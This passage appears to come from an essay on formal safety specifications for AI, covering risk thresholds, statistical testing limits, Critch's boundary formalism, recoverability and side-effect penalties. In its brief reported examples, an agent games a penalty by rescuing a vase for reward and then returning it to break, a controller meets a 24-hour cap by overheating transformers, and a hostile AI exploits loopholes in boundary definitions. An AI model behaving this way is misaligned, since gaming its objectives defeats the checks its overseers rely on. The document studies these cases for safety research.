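Some harms appear only after the horizon ends. The grid controller could avoid blackouts today by running transformers hotter than it should, even if their insulation then fails next winter. This would satisfy a 24-hour cap. AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit companies' planning cycles, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years.

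One solution is to use a longer horizon for harm than for action. The specification could let the controller act for 24 hours before the region's engineers take back control, and limit the chance of a blackout over the following year. The verifier would then need a model of how the equipment ages and how the engineers would respond. This model will be less accurate than the one for a single day, so the bound will be looser. The alternative is to restrict the condition the grid may be in when the controller hands it back, for example by capping the total wear on each transformer. This is easier to check, but it covers only the delayed harms that somebody has thought of.

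### What testing can establish

An operator might hope to avoid these problems by running the controller for a long time and counting failures. If a system fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, it has a probability of $e^{-\lambda t}$ of running for $t$ hours without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in a billion hours, testers need a failure-free run so long that a worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

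$$e^{-\lambda t} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \text{ billion hours}.$$

This is about 342,000 years for one copy. Butler and Finelli use the same model for a system that must fail on fewer than 1 in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculate that if 10,000 copies of a system that exactly met this limit were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

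Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in $k$ takes about $3k$ trials without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles, which is a little generous. A car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the distance without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3 million miles without one.

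Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help much either, because the faults that cause errors most often show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging record of one small program and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take 340,000 years.

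The grid controller's cap is much less demanding. Showing a risk below 1 in 10,000 per day takes about 30,000 days without a blackout, which is 82 years on one grid or a month on 1,000 simulated grids. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the software that evaluates its results are correct.

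Proofs have a similar limitation. A verifier can establish lower probability bounds than testing can, because it covers every case in the model at once, but people still need evidence of how accurate the model is. To show by counting alone that $\epsilon$ is below 1 in a billion per step, they would need 3 billion correct predictions in a row, or 95 years of data from one grid at one prediction per second. A model is easier to test than a controller, because engineers can compare it with records from many grids without putting anyone at risk. For parts such as cables, they can also use well-tested physics. Records are least useful for rare conditions, and a new controller may put the grid in those conditions more often than its predecessors did.

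### Risk thresholds proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three types of threshold for advanced AI. A compute threshold is based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so this threshold should serve as a first filter. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm, as limits in aviation do. Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three but the hardest to apply.

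When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI companies had published capability thresholds but no clear limits on the risk they would accept. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that year to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them define these by capabilities. Koessler and colleagues thought companies were mostly asking whether a capability could cause a disaster and paying little attention to how likely a disaster was.

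"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In an invented example, a government tolerates an added risk of 1 in 100,000 per year that a model enables an attack that kills 1,000 people, and analysts expect two groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. No test can measure such a small difference, so the company would instead identify a capability that the model must lack for the increase to plausibly stay within that limit, and test for that capability.

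Koessler and colleagues also list what a threshold has to define: the types of harm, the period, the places, and the kinds of causation that count. A threshold might include attacks by people who use the model but exclude the effects of unemployment, for example. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, they prefer to limit the increase that the AI causes, measured in absolute terms. (A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.)

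This raises the same baseline question as the counterfactual cap on harm. If the comparison is with a world that already contains competitors' AI systems, a company can argue that its model adds little risk because somebody else would release a similar one. If every company argued this, the total risk would keep rising while each company stayed within its threshold. A regulator would also need to cap the total risk for a danger that several companies create together.

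### Objections to numerical thresholds

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers don't have a good understanding of why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues accept this and conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

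Some safety engineers go further and reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected colleagues who think that demanding such figures wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others argue that since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of 1 in a billion, regulators are right to certify aircraft software on the basis of good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any argument about which practices are better is an argument about which lead to fewer accidents, and therefore about probabilities. They also note how little evidence anyone has collected on how well the practices work. In 2011, even users of IEC 61508 did not agree on what following the practices for a given integrity level proves about a system's reliability.

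They recommend stating a confidence level with every claim, and this can change the result dramatically. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that the grid controller's risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per day. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is a controller that is certain to fail, and the overall probability of a blackout could be as high as

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0101.$$

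This is about 100 times the cap, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the claim. Better evidence for the model could reduce it a great deal, but a tighter proof would barely change it. I think the best reply to people who regard such numbers as false precision is that the calculation makes the doubt visible and shows where more work would help.

Not every system needs such extreme figures. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

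Thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company that has to show a risk below 1 in 100,000 can usually find assumptions that give that result. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, and that companies use outside assessors and ask each to judge only one step toward a disaster, so that no assessor controls the final figure. They also argue that having no threshold makes it even easier to justify a risk, because a company can decide that the risk is acceptable after seeing how large it is.

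Choosing a threshold means deciding how much a life is worth and how to weigh future generations, and people disagree about both. But a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk on everyone's behalf, whether or not it has stated that level. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the threshold.

The advice that thresholds should only inform decisions is hard to reconcile with guaranteed-safe AI, where a system may run if its bound falls in the permissible set. A reasonable compromise is to keep a controller off the grid if its bound exceeds the cap, and to still require approval from people who have examined the model and the evidence for it if the bound meets the cap.

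## Protecting the boundaries of people and systems

The boundary proposal would forbid an AI from crossing whatever separates a person, organisation or device from its surroundings, such as skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Capping the probability of harm requires a definition of harm, so somebody has to judge what each person was entitled to expect. The boundary proposal tries to avoid most of that work, because a stabbing or a break-in on a company's server crosses a boundary whatever the victim's tastes and values are.

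Andrew Critch developed the idea in his 2022 "Boundaries" sequence, where he wanted to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Preferences vary between people, but he hoped to define boundaries using only causation and information, so that parties with little else in common could agree on whether anyone had crossed one. He suspects that groups of living things tend to develop norms of respecting boundaries for this reason. He thinks this might be provable as a theorem, although he calls the idea speculation.

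### Critch's definition

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the complete state of the world at each time step into four parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | For a person | For a rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Interior $V$ (Critch's word is "viscera") | Organs, memories | Memory and stored files |
| Active boundary $A$, which the interior mainly controls | Speech, movements | Outgoing traffic |
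| Passive boundary $P$, which the environment mainly controls | Light on the retina, pressure on the skin | Incoming traffic |
| Environment $E$ | Everything else | Everything else, including other customers' programs |

In the ideal case, the environment affects the interior only through the passive boundary, and the interior affects the environment only through the active boundary. The boundary is then a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. Critch's full name for a boundary is an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has separate inward and outward channels, and approximate because real boundaries leak. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) gives airborne viruses and the brain waves a person unintentionally emits as examples of leaks.

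Critch measures leaks with conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$. This is the number of bits by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, on average, for someone who already knows $Z$. Inward leaks are infiltration and outward leaks are exfiltration:

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\ I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\ I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

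Here $\operatorname{Agg}_t$ combines the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is zero if someone who knows the full state of the server and its traffic cannot predict the server's next state any better by also looking at the rest of the world. Exfiltration covers mind-reading and spying. A ban on exfiltration resembles noninterference in computer security, except that the interior may still send out anything through the active boundary.

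Suppose another program on the same physical machine holds a secret bit, a fresh coin flip every second, that never shows up in the server's incoming traffic. One second in ten, a hardware fault copies the bit straight into the server's memory and leaves a mark showing that it has done so. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it is enough to ask how much the memory reveals about the bit. An observer who hasn't looked at the memory is uncertain by one full bit. An observer who has looked knows the bit in one second out of ten and is as uncertain as before in the other nine. Infiltration is therefore

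$$1 - (0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1) = 0.1 \text{ bit per step}.$$

Infiltration depends heavily on the mark. If the fault left no mark, and the memory held a random bit of its own in the other nine seconds, the memory would match the secret bit 55% of the time. Infiltration would fall to about 0.007 bit, even though the fault would overwrite the memory just as often. If the secret bit were known to always be 1, infiltration would be zero, because there would be nothing to learn.

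Infiltration thus measures how much information gets in, which can be very different from how much damage it does. It also depends on the probabilities in the world model, so an attack that the modellers regard as certain adds nothing to it. A specification writer could address this by asking how the interior changes when somebody deliberately changes the environment, instead of relying on the correlations in one distribution.

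Critch also requires that the interior and boundary together make decisions that preserve the whole arrangement. He represents these decisions with a rule that takes the current values of $V$, $A$ and $P$ and gives probabilities for the next values of $V$ and $A$. The rule omits the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. In this account, an organism survives as long as its rule continues to describe its behavior well.

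Scott Garrabrant, whose own theory of agents is closely related, called the post his favourite on the forum that year but disagreed with parts of it. He doubts that every boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since both sides, or neither, might control a feature such as a hand that somebody else is shaking. Critch suggested calculating how much each side contributes to a feature and assigning the feature to the larger contributor. Garrabrant also objects to the definition's use of a single clock. Dalrymple agrees, and in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he says he would prefer an ordering that records only which events causally precede which.

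### A minimal morality for powerful AI

Dalrymple wants to use boundaries to write formal prohibitions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. Lakin called this an "MVP morality", after the minimum viable product a start-up releases first, and Dalrymple endorsed the description. Boundaries would supply most of the prohibitions needed for the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Both expect to need a few other requirements, such as clean air and water.

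*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) reports Dalrymple's view that boundaries would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer. This leaves open whether only the AI's own boundary crossings count or also those by others. A rule that the AI must not cross anyone's boundary would forbid it from releasing a virus but would not require it to act against one that spread from bats, just as a counterfactual cap on blackouts allows a controller to do nothing. To cover natural pandemics or murders by other people, the specification would have to require the AI to defend boundaries against crossings it didn't cause.

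Dalrymple has sketched a "night watchman" AI of this kind. If $b_i$ is the extent to which somebody has violated citizen $i$'s boundary, and $r_i$ is how far the citizen falls short of a baseline of natural resources, its score is

$$U = \min_i\ \min(-b_i,\ -r_i).$$

The score depends only on whoever fares worst, so the AI cannot make up for injuring one person by helping a million others. But the night watchman would need enough power to make credible threats of force, and Dalrymple accepts that everything would then depend on it never failing. A rule about the AI's own actions achieves less but doesn't require building such a system.

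### Consent and invited entry

A system that protects people's boundaries has to allow others to cross them when those people want it. Dalrymple's example is a surgeon who cuts out a tumour with the patient's consent. An overzealous system would prevent the operation.

Critch discusses a simpler case, in which two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA. If each opens because of its own decision rule, he counts this as a crossing but not a violation. The same applies to a vaccination that the patient agrees to and to a dinner guest entering a house. But the formula for infiltration can give the same number of bits for a requested vaccination and a forced one, so the specification needs a separate condition for consent.

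One suggestion is to treat a boundary as a filter that its owner sets, as a homeowner lets in guests and keeps out burglars. However, someone who manipulates the owner can get them to let in harmful things. Cells have the same problem with viruses, which often get in through the cell's own entry mechanisms, much as nutrients do. A reader who raised this problem saw no way to distinguish the virus from the nutrient without referring to the cell's preferences, which boundaries were meant to replace.

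Critch hopes to find "boundary protocols", general procedures for dealing with other agents that would include asking permission. Dalrymple thinks these would be strictly better than his own version if they worked, but in 2024 he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

Consent is also hard to separate from the question of which boundaries exist. Readers of the dialogue with Dalrymple asked when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol someone can put in another person's food before violating that person's boundary. One reader suggested starting from the boundaries the law already protects. This would be practical, but the specification would then include any flaws in the law.

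### Seven test cases

A reader listed seven awkward cases in the comments on Lakin's January 2024 post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, and Dalrymple answered each of them.

In this proposal, a boundary divides a causal model rather than physical space. An AI crosses the boundary when it makes a model that respects the boundary predict worse than one that has the same variables but allows any influence across it. If both models fit as well as possible and their errors are measured in bits of surprise, the difference between their errors is what Critch calls infiltration.

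| Case | Does it cross a boundary? | Dalrymple's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Sound normally reaches people through their senses, though a sound that caused injury would cross |
| Destroying someone's food sources | Almost surely not | The specification has to secure food and water separately |
| Keeping a cure from a dying person | No | Leaving out a helpful action has no counterfactual impact |
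| Enclosing a house in concrete with someone inside | Probably | The model predicts that people can walk to a nearby street |
| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not | They have the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad deal to someone who has just seen an advert and will accept it | No | The offer exploits a tendency that nobody has corrupted |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works like ordinary human influence |

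An AI could starve a city and still satisfy this version of the safety property, though most people would call destroying someone's food a serious attack. Dalrymple's separate requirement to provide food solves this problem, but such requirements cover only the necessities that somebody has remembered to list. Lakin's alternative, extending boundaries to what people own, would protect a farmer's field but not the customers who rely on the farmer.

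Dalrymple points out an odd consequence of the answer about concrete. For someone who is already a prisoner, more concrete makes no difference to the predictions, so it doesn't count as a further boundary crossing. A definition based on what is normal for a person gives less protection to anyone whose normal life is already bad.

Dalrymple calls the advert a weak point of the whole concept. Persuasion enters through the eyes and ears, where a person's boundary is open by design. He would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from sending people any messages, and have AI systems of roughly human ability reject any action they could interpret as a message. He also mentions testing for deception, but this would require modelling mental states as beliefs about the world, which is not entirely accurate. In a comment on Lakin's earlier post, another reader argued that closing every hidden channel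 into a mind does little good if an attacker can take over the mind through the remaining channels.

### An AI that wants to hurt someone

Suppose Bob wants to hurt Steve using an AI that has to leave Steve's boundary intact. Bob could have the AI create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer without letting Steve find out. Nothing inside Steve's boundary would change. The commenter who gave this example under Lakin's 2024 post thinks designers could rule it out once they had thought of it, but that a clever AI with the same aim would find other ways to hurt Steve that no human had thought of.

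A separate post draws a stronger conclusion about autonomous AI systems that take their goals from billions of people. It argues that designers can't block attacks they can't imagine, so they have to prevent the AI from adopting the goal of hurting someone in the first place. Each person's boundary must therefore extend to the decision about which preferences concerning that person the AI adopts. Everyone can have this protection at once, which would be impossible if each boundary covered everything a person cared about, because two people might want different things for the same monument. The post argues only that the extension is necessary, and accepts that an AI could satisfy it and still behave terribly.

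This requirement is awkward for guaranteed-safe AI, which aims to work even for a black-box AI whose preferences nobody can read. In Dalrymple's plan, the AI can only propose policies, which a verifier then checks. This gives a hostile AI fewer opportunities, but the AI could still exploit loopholes in the definition of a boundary.

Another reader doubts that any precise definition of a boundary can both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. It is easy to think of ways to torture someone without crossing a narrow boundary. If the boundary includes everything about a person, people cross each other's boundaries all the time, and applying the rule requires guessing what everyone would consent to. A third reader replied that nobody has proved this for every possible boundary. That is true, but the seven cases fit the pattern well.

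### Agents that move

People also move, which is a problem for any definition that uses a fixed set of variables. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) illustrates this with an argument by Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a grasshopper in it will jump left or right depending on where a shadow falls. A Markov blanket is defined for the model as a whole, before the direction of the jump is known, so it has to enclose the same regions in either case. A blanket that encloses only the left landing place will miss the grasshopper if it jumps right, while one that encloses both will include a place where the grasshopper didn't land.

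Modellers could avoid this by giving the grasshopper its own variable that follows it wherever it goes, but to do that they must already have identified the grasshopper, so they don't need a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. He said a blanket could consist of any quantities that modellers can calculate from the state of the world, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski then added a note to the post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must relate nicely to a causal model.

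The withdrawal creates a problem because a quantity calculated from the whole state of the world may have no clear place in a causal graph. That makes it hard to tell whether the quantity is an input or an output, a distinction Critch's definition requires. Wentworth also accepted that the simplest setup lacks an account of where the agent is. So although a blanket can in principle follow a moving person, whoever writes the specification still needs a way to locate that person.

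### Finding boundaries automatically

An AI that has to respect everyone's boundaries would ideally find them in data by itself, but some philosophers and scientists think that using Markov blankets to do this misunderstands the concept. Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the concept began as a tool for making inferences within a model, and that researchers have confused it with a physical boundary between an organism and its environment.

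Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that a Markov blanket by itself shows only one possible way to divide up a system. They look for the blanket that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves. Their algorithm labels every observed element at every moment as object, boundary or environment. It then fits equations in which object and environment never influence each other directly, revises the labels, and repeats. The labels can change over time, so the boundary can move.

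The new method was tested on four small simulations, including Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks out a ball at the other. An older method with fixed labels always found one object, centred on the middle ball. The new method usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that mostly appeared only during collisions. In its second most common result, the still balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.

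On a burning fuse, the algorithm usually identified the flame as the object and tracked it until it went out. It sometimes identified the burned part of the fuse instead, even though the flame scored better on the algorithm's own measure of fit. In a simulation of a cell-like cluster of particles, Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects and the algorithm found five, including early and late forms of the membrane and loose and tight forms of the nucleus.

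These results show that software can track a boundary as matter flows through it, which earlier methods could not do. However, the algorithm found parts and stages of the cell, but no single object corresponding to the whole cell. In the cradle, even the distinction between object and environment is a matter of labelling. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, points out that it finds whichever blanket the data support best, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean. But a specification has to protect Steve even if the simplest description of the data doesn't include Steve.

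*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a program that looks specifically for agents. The program discards variables that rarely change, groups the rest by mutual information, and tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small information leak. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Once a grouping passes, the program sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and interior.

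Zarncke tested the method on data from simple simulated controllers. It quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted, as well as agents that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight. It also tended to misclassify variables that seldom changed. The method needs data from inside the agents, which nobody has for people, and the number of combinations to check grows very quickly with the number of variables. Zarncke says it cannot yet find agents in real-world data. The merging is especially worrying because people interact all the time, and a program that treated a married couple as one agent would not register violence between them as a boundary crossing.

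Experiments could tell apart agents that look the same in passive observations. DeepMind (2022) defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change, and describes a procedure for testing whether a system contains one. For example, if someone reversed a thermostat's wiring so that "on" cooled the room, an agent would learn to press "off" when it was cold, while an ordinary thermostat would behave as before. Lakin asked a researcher in this line of work whether it could find agents in the real world, and got the impression that it possibly could.

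None of the simulations by Beck and Ramstead or Zarncke tested an AI that had to respect the boundaries the software found. But guaranteed-safe AI may not need to discover boundaries automatically. In Dalrymple's main plan, people help build the world model, so they could mark the boundaries in it by hand. Boundaries are easiest to mark in computer systems. Lakin suggests using cryptography and formal methods to ensure that only the processes that need a resource hold the keys to it. The software agent's cloud provider could protect other customers' files this way without a general theory of what a boundary is.

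## Requiring that effects can be reversed

Unlike a boundary rule, which forbids certain effects outright, a reversibility requirement lets a system make mistakes as long as people can repair them. It suits cases where people can't list every bad effect in advance but would recognise one when they saw it.

Taken literally, though, a requirement that effects be reversible would forbid every action. Each order from the grid controller wears a battery slightly, warms a cable and adds a line to a log, and no later order can undo all of these changes exactly. A specification writer therefore has to say which differences between states matter, who must be able to reverse them, by when and with what resources. For the grid, the specification might require the region's engineers to be able to restore power to every customer within 24 hours, using equipment they already have.

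Each of these choices can change whether an effect counts as reversible. If only the controller can restart the grid, the engineers depend on it just when it may have gone wrong. And if the state includes patients on home ventilators, a blackout that kills one of them is irreversible, even if power returns within an hour.

### Possible, and possible in time

In classical planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts. Applied to a whole deployment, this definition would require that people can return to the starting state $s_0$ from every state the system may bring about. That is often the wrong requirement because, for example, if the controller takes over during a blackout, it would have to preserve a way back to the blackout.

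Recoverability replaces $s_0$ with a set $G$ of acceptable states. Branching-time logic can express the simplest version by adding "on every continuation" ($\forall$) and "on some continuation" ($\exists$) to the usual temporal operators:

$$\forall\Box\,\exists\Diamond\, G.$$

The formula means that an acceptable state can always still be reached. This is much weaker than $\forall\Box\,\forall\Diamond\, G$, which requires that an acceptable state always eventually occurs. A permanent blackout satisfies the weaker formula as long as somebody could always have ended it, even if that was extremely unlikely. But the stronger formula would make the controller responsible for whether engineers come to work to restore power.

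What a writer usually wants lies between the two. People must have a plan that works, though they may choose not to use it. Let $\rho$ be a recovery plan that the engineers can follow using what they observe. For every state $s$ that the system may bring about, the requirement is then

$$\exists \rho:\quad \inf_{p}\ \Pr\nolimits_{p}(G \text{ within time } T \text{ and budget } c \mid s, \rho) \ \ge\ 1-\epsilon,$$

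where $p$ ranges over every way of resolving the model's uncertainty. One plan has to work in all these cases, because the engineers won't know which case they are in. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two equally likely maps. Each map has a way home, but in different directions, so a traveller who doesn't know which map is right cannot count on getting back.

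### The grid in four states

Suppose the grid has four states, and the acceptable ones are "normal" and "degraded" (some lines are out of service, but everyone has power). After a blackout, each attempt to restart the grid takes four hours. An attempt succeeds 90% of the time in ordinary weather and 50% of the time in the worst cold, and the attempts are independent. The specification requires at least a 99% chance of recovery within 24 hours, which leaves time for six attempts.

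| State | Recovery with no deadline | Chance within 24 hours, ordinary weather | Chance within 24 hours, worst weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Possible | 100% | 100% |
| Degraded | Possible | 100% | 100% |
| Blackout | Possible | 99.9999% | 98.4% |
| Destroyed transformer | Possible | 0% | 0% |

Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, and utilities have recently waited about two to four years for one. Because a burned-out transformer can eventually be replaced, a controller that burns one out meets the requirement if there is no deadline, but fails it if the effect must be reversed within 24 hours.

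The blackout passes in ordinary weather and narrowly fails in the worst weather. If practice raised the engineers' success rate in the cold from 50% to 60%, the chance of recovery would be 99.6% and the blackout would pass without any change to the controller. Recoverability therefore depends on the people doing the repair as well as on the AI. The requirement also doesn't limit harm that people can repair. A controller that blacked out the region every evening could satisfy it if the engineers restored power by morning, so a cap on the probability of harm is still necessary.

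A verifier can calculate these chances backwards from the deadline, much as it calculates the worst-case risk of a blackout. Let $W_k(s)$ be the guaranteed chance of recovery within $k$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 for every acceptable state, and $W_0(s)$ is 0 for the rest. If the engineers can observe the state, then for every other state

$$W_k(s) = \max_{a}\ \inf_{q \,\in\, m(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,W_{k-1}(s').$$

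Here the engineers choose the best action $a$, assuming the worst case for the unknowns. The states where $W_T$ is at least 0.99 form a recoverable set. "Never leave the recoverable set" is an ordinary safety property, and in effect an operating limit, so a monitor can check it without considering every possible future again.

However, lightning might destroy a transformer whatever the controller does, so nobody can promise that the system never leaves the set. The practical version caps the probability that the controller causes it to leave. A list of permitted states isn't enough for this. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that the same state can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because the risk depends on how often the system visits it.

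### Robots that can get home

Moldovan and Abbeel were working on robots that learn by trial and error. Most exploration algorithms assumed that the environment was *ergodic*, meaning that a robot can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually make good any mistake. A crashed helicopter can't. They therefore call an exploration policy $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ with

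$$\Pr(\text{the robot gets home from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\ \ge\ \delta,$$

where $S_T$ is the robot's state when somebody recalls it. The probability also covers the robot's uncertainty about how the world works.

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm first finds the best way home from each state, with a penalty for uncertainty, and then plans the exploration so that the way home stays good enough. It worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares, but it sometimes explores less than it safely could. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtained similar guarantees with less computation by starting from places already known to be safe and expanding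 outwards. Both guarantees depend on the robot's assumptions about its surroundings being correct.

### Relative reachability

A robot that can get home may still have broken things on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, try to discourage this without listing everything the robot might break. Let $R(x;y)$ measure how easily the agent can reach state $y$ from state $x$:

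$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\,\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}.$$

$N_\pi$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma$ is 1, $R$ is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The penalty for being in state $s_t$ instead of a baseline state $s'_t$ is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big).$$

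A simpler penalty would measure only how hard it is to return to the baseline. It would give any irreversible action the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking another. Relative reachability raises the penalty with each broken vase, but by less each time if all states are weighted equally. Suppose a state is described only by whether each of $n$ vases is whole or broken. Breaking $k$ of them makes all but a $2^{-k}$ share of the states unreachable, so with $\gamma = 1$ the penalty is $1 - 2^{-k}$. That is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten, so in a room of a hundred vases, breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value. This would help, but someone would have to choose the weights, which would bring back many of the value judgments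 the method was meant to avoid.

### Choosing the baseline

The penalty also depends on the baseline, and each of the three baselines Krakovna and colleagues compare can lead to bad behaviour. The grid examples are invented.

| Baseline | The present is compared with | Possible bad behaviour | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It prevents changes that other people make | It stops engineers from dismantling an old power station |
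| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It undoes the good it has just done | It earns a reward for preventing a blackout and then causes one |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It ignores damage that skipping the action would also have caused | If a second without orders would ruin a transformer, ruining it costs nothing |

They tested the baselines on small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, because eating it can't be undone. Agents using the other two baselines left it there.

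In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would break if it stayed on a conveyor belt. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so breaking it removed the penalty. The stepwise baseline prevented this because it penalises each action only once.

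A third world contained a box that the agent had to push aside. The simpler penalty failed with every baseline because it penalized pushing the box into a corner, where it would stay for good, no more than pushing it somewhere it could be moved back from. Relative reachability succeeded with every baseline, as did attainable utility, a related measure that tracks the agent's ability to pursue various goals instead of its ability to reach states.

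The stepwise baseline needs an extra calculation to catch delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with and without the latest action, leaving the agent idle afterwards in both cases. They acknowledge that idling is a poor default for some tasks. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so the baseline already includes a crash, and an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee. The exact method is practical only in very small environments because it compares all pairs of states.

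A penalty on irreversible effects does not guarantee that an agent will avoid them, because a large enough reward outweighs it. The choice of a penalty was deliberate, since a strict ban would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. For guaranteed-safe AI, a specification could instead cap relative reachability. This measure already lies between 0 and 1, as the formal definition of a specification requires, and the cap could be loose enough to allow breaking the eggs.

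### Learning which steps are irreversible

In a larger world, a system might learn from experience which actions it cannot undo. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a way to do this without human labels. They train a neural network to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse change. Because broken vases never become whole again, the network learns that breaking one is irreversible.

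*When to Ask for Help* (2022) similarly trains a classifier to recognise states a robot can't get out of, and uses it to decide when the robot should call a person. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for looking only a fixed time ahead and using one threshold everywhere. It replaces the network with a running estimate based on the agent's own experience, and adds an explicit rollback when a step looks bad. These methods can make learning less wasteful, but they offer little to a verifier, because the most important irreversible events are ones that nobody wants in the training data, and a network's guess about them is not a sound bound.

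### What software agents can undo

Effects should be easier to reverse in software, since computers can copy their own state. Restoring a state exactly still requires three conditions, according to Waghmare and Sufi (2026) in *Can You Undo It?* Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have permission, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi also sort actions into five classes, illustrated here with invented examples for the software agent.

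| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect outside the agent | Reading a manual |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Renting a machine, which the agent can return but must pay for |
| R3 | Hard to recover from | Removing other users' access |
| R4 | Irreversible | Emailing a customer's medical record to a stranger |

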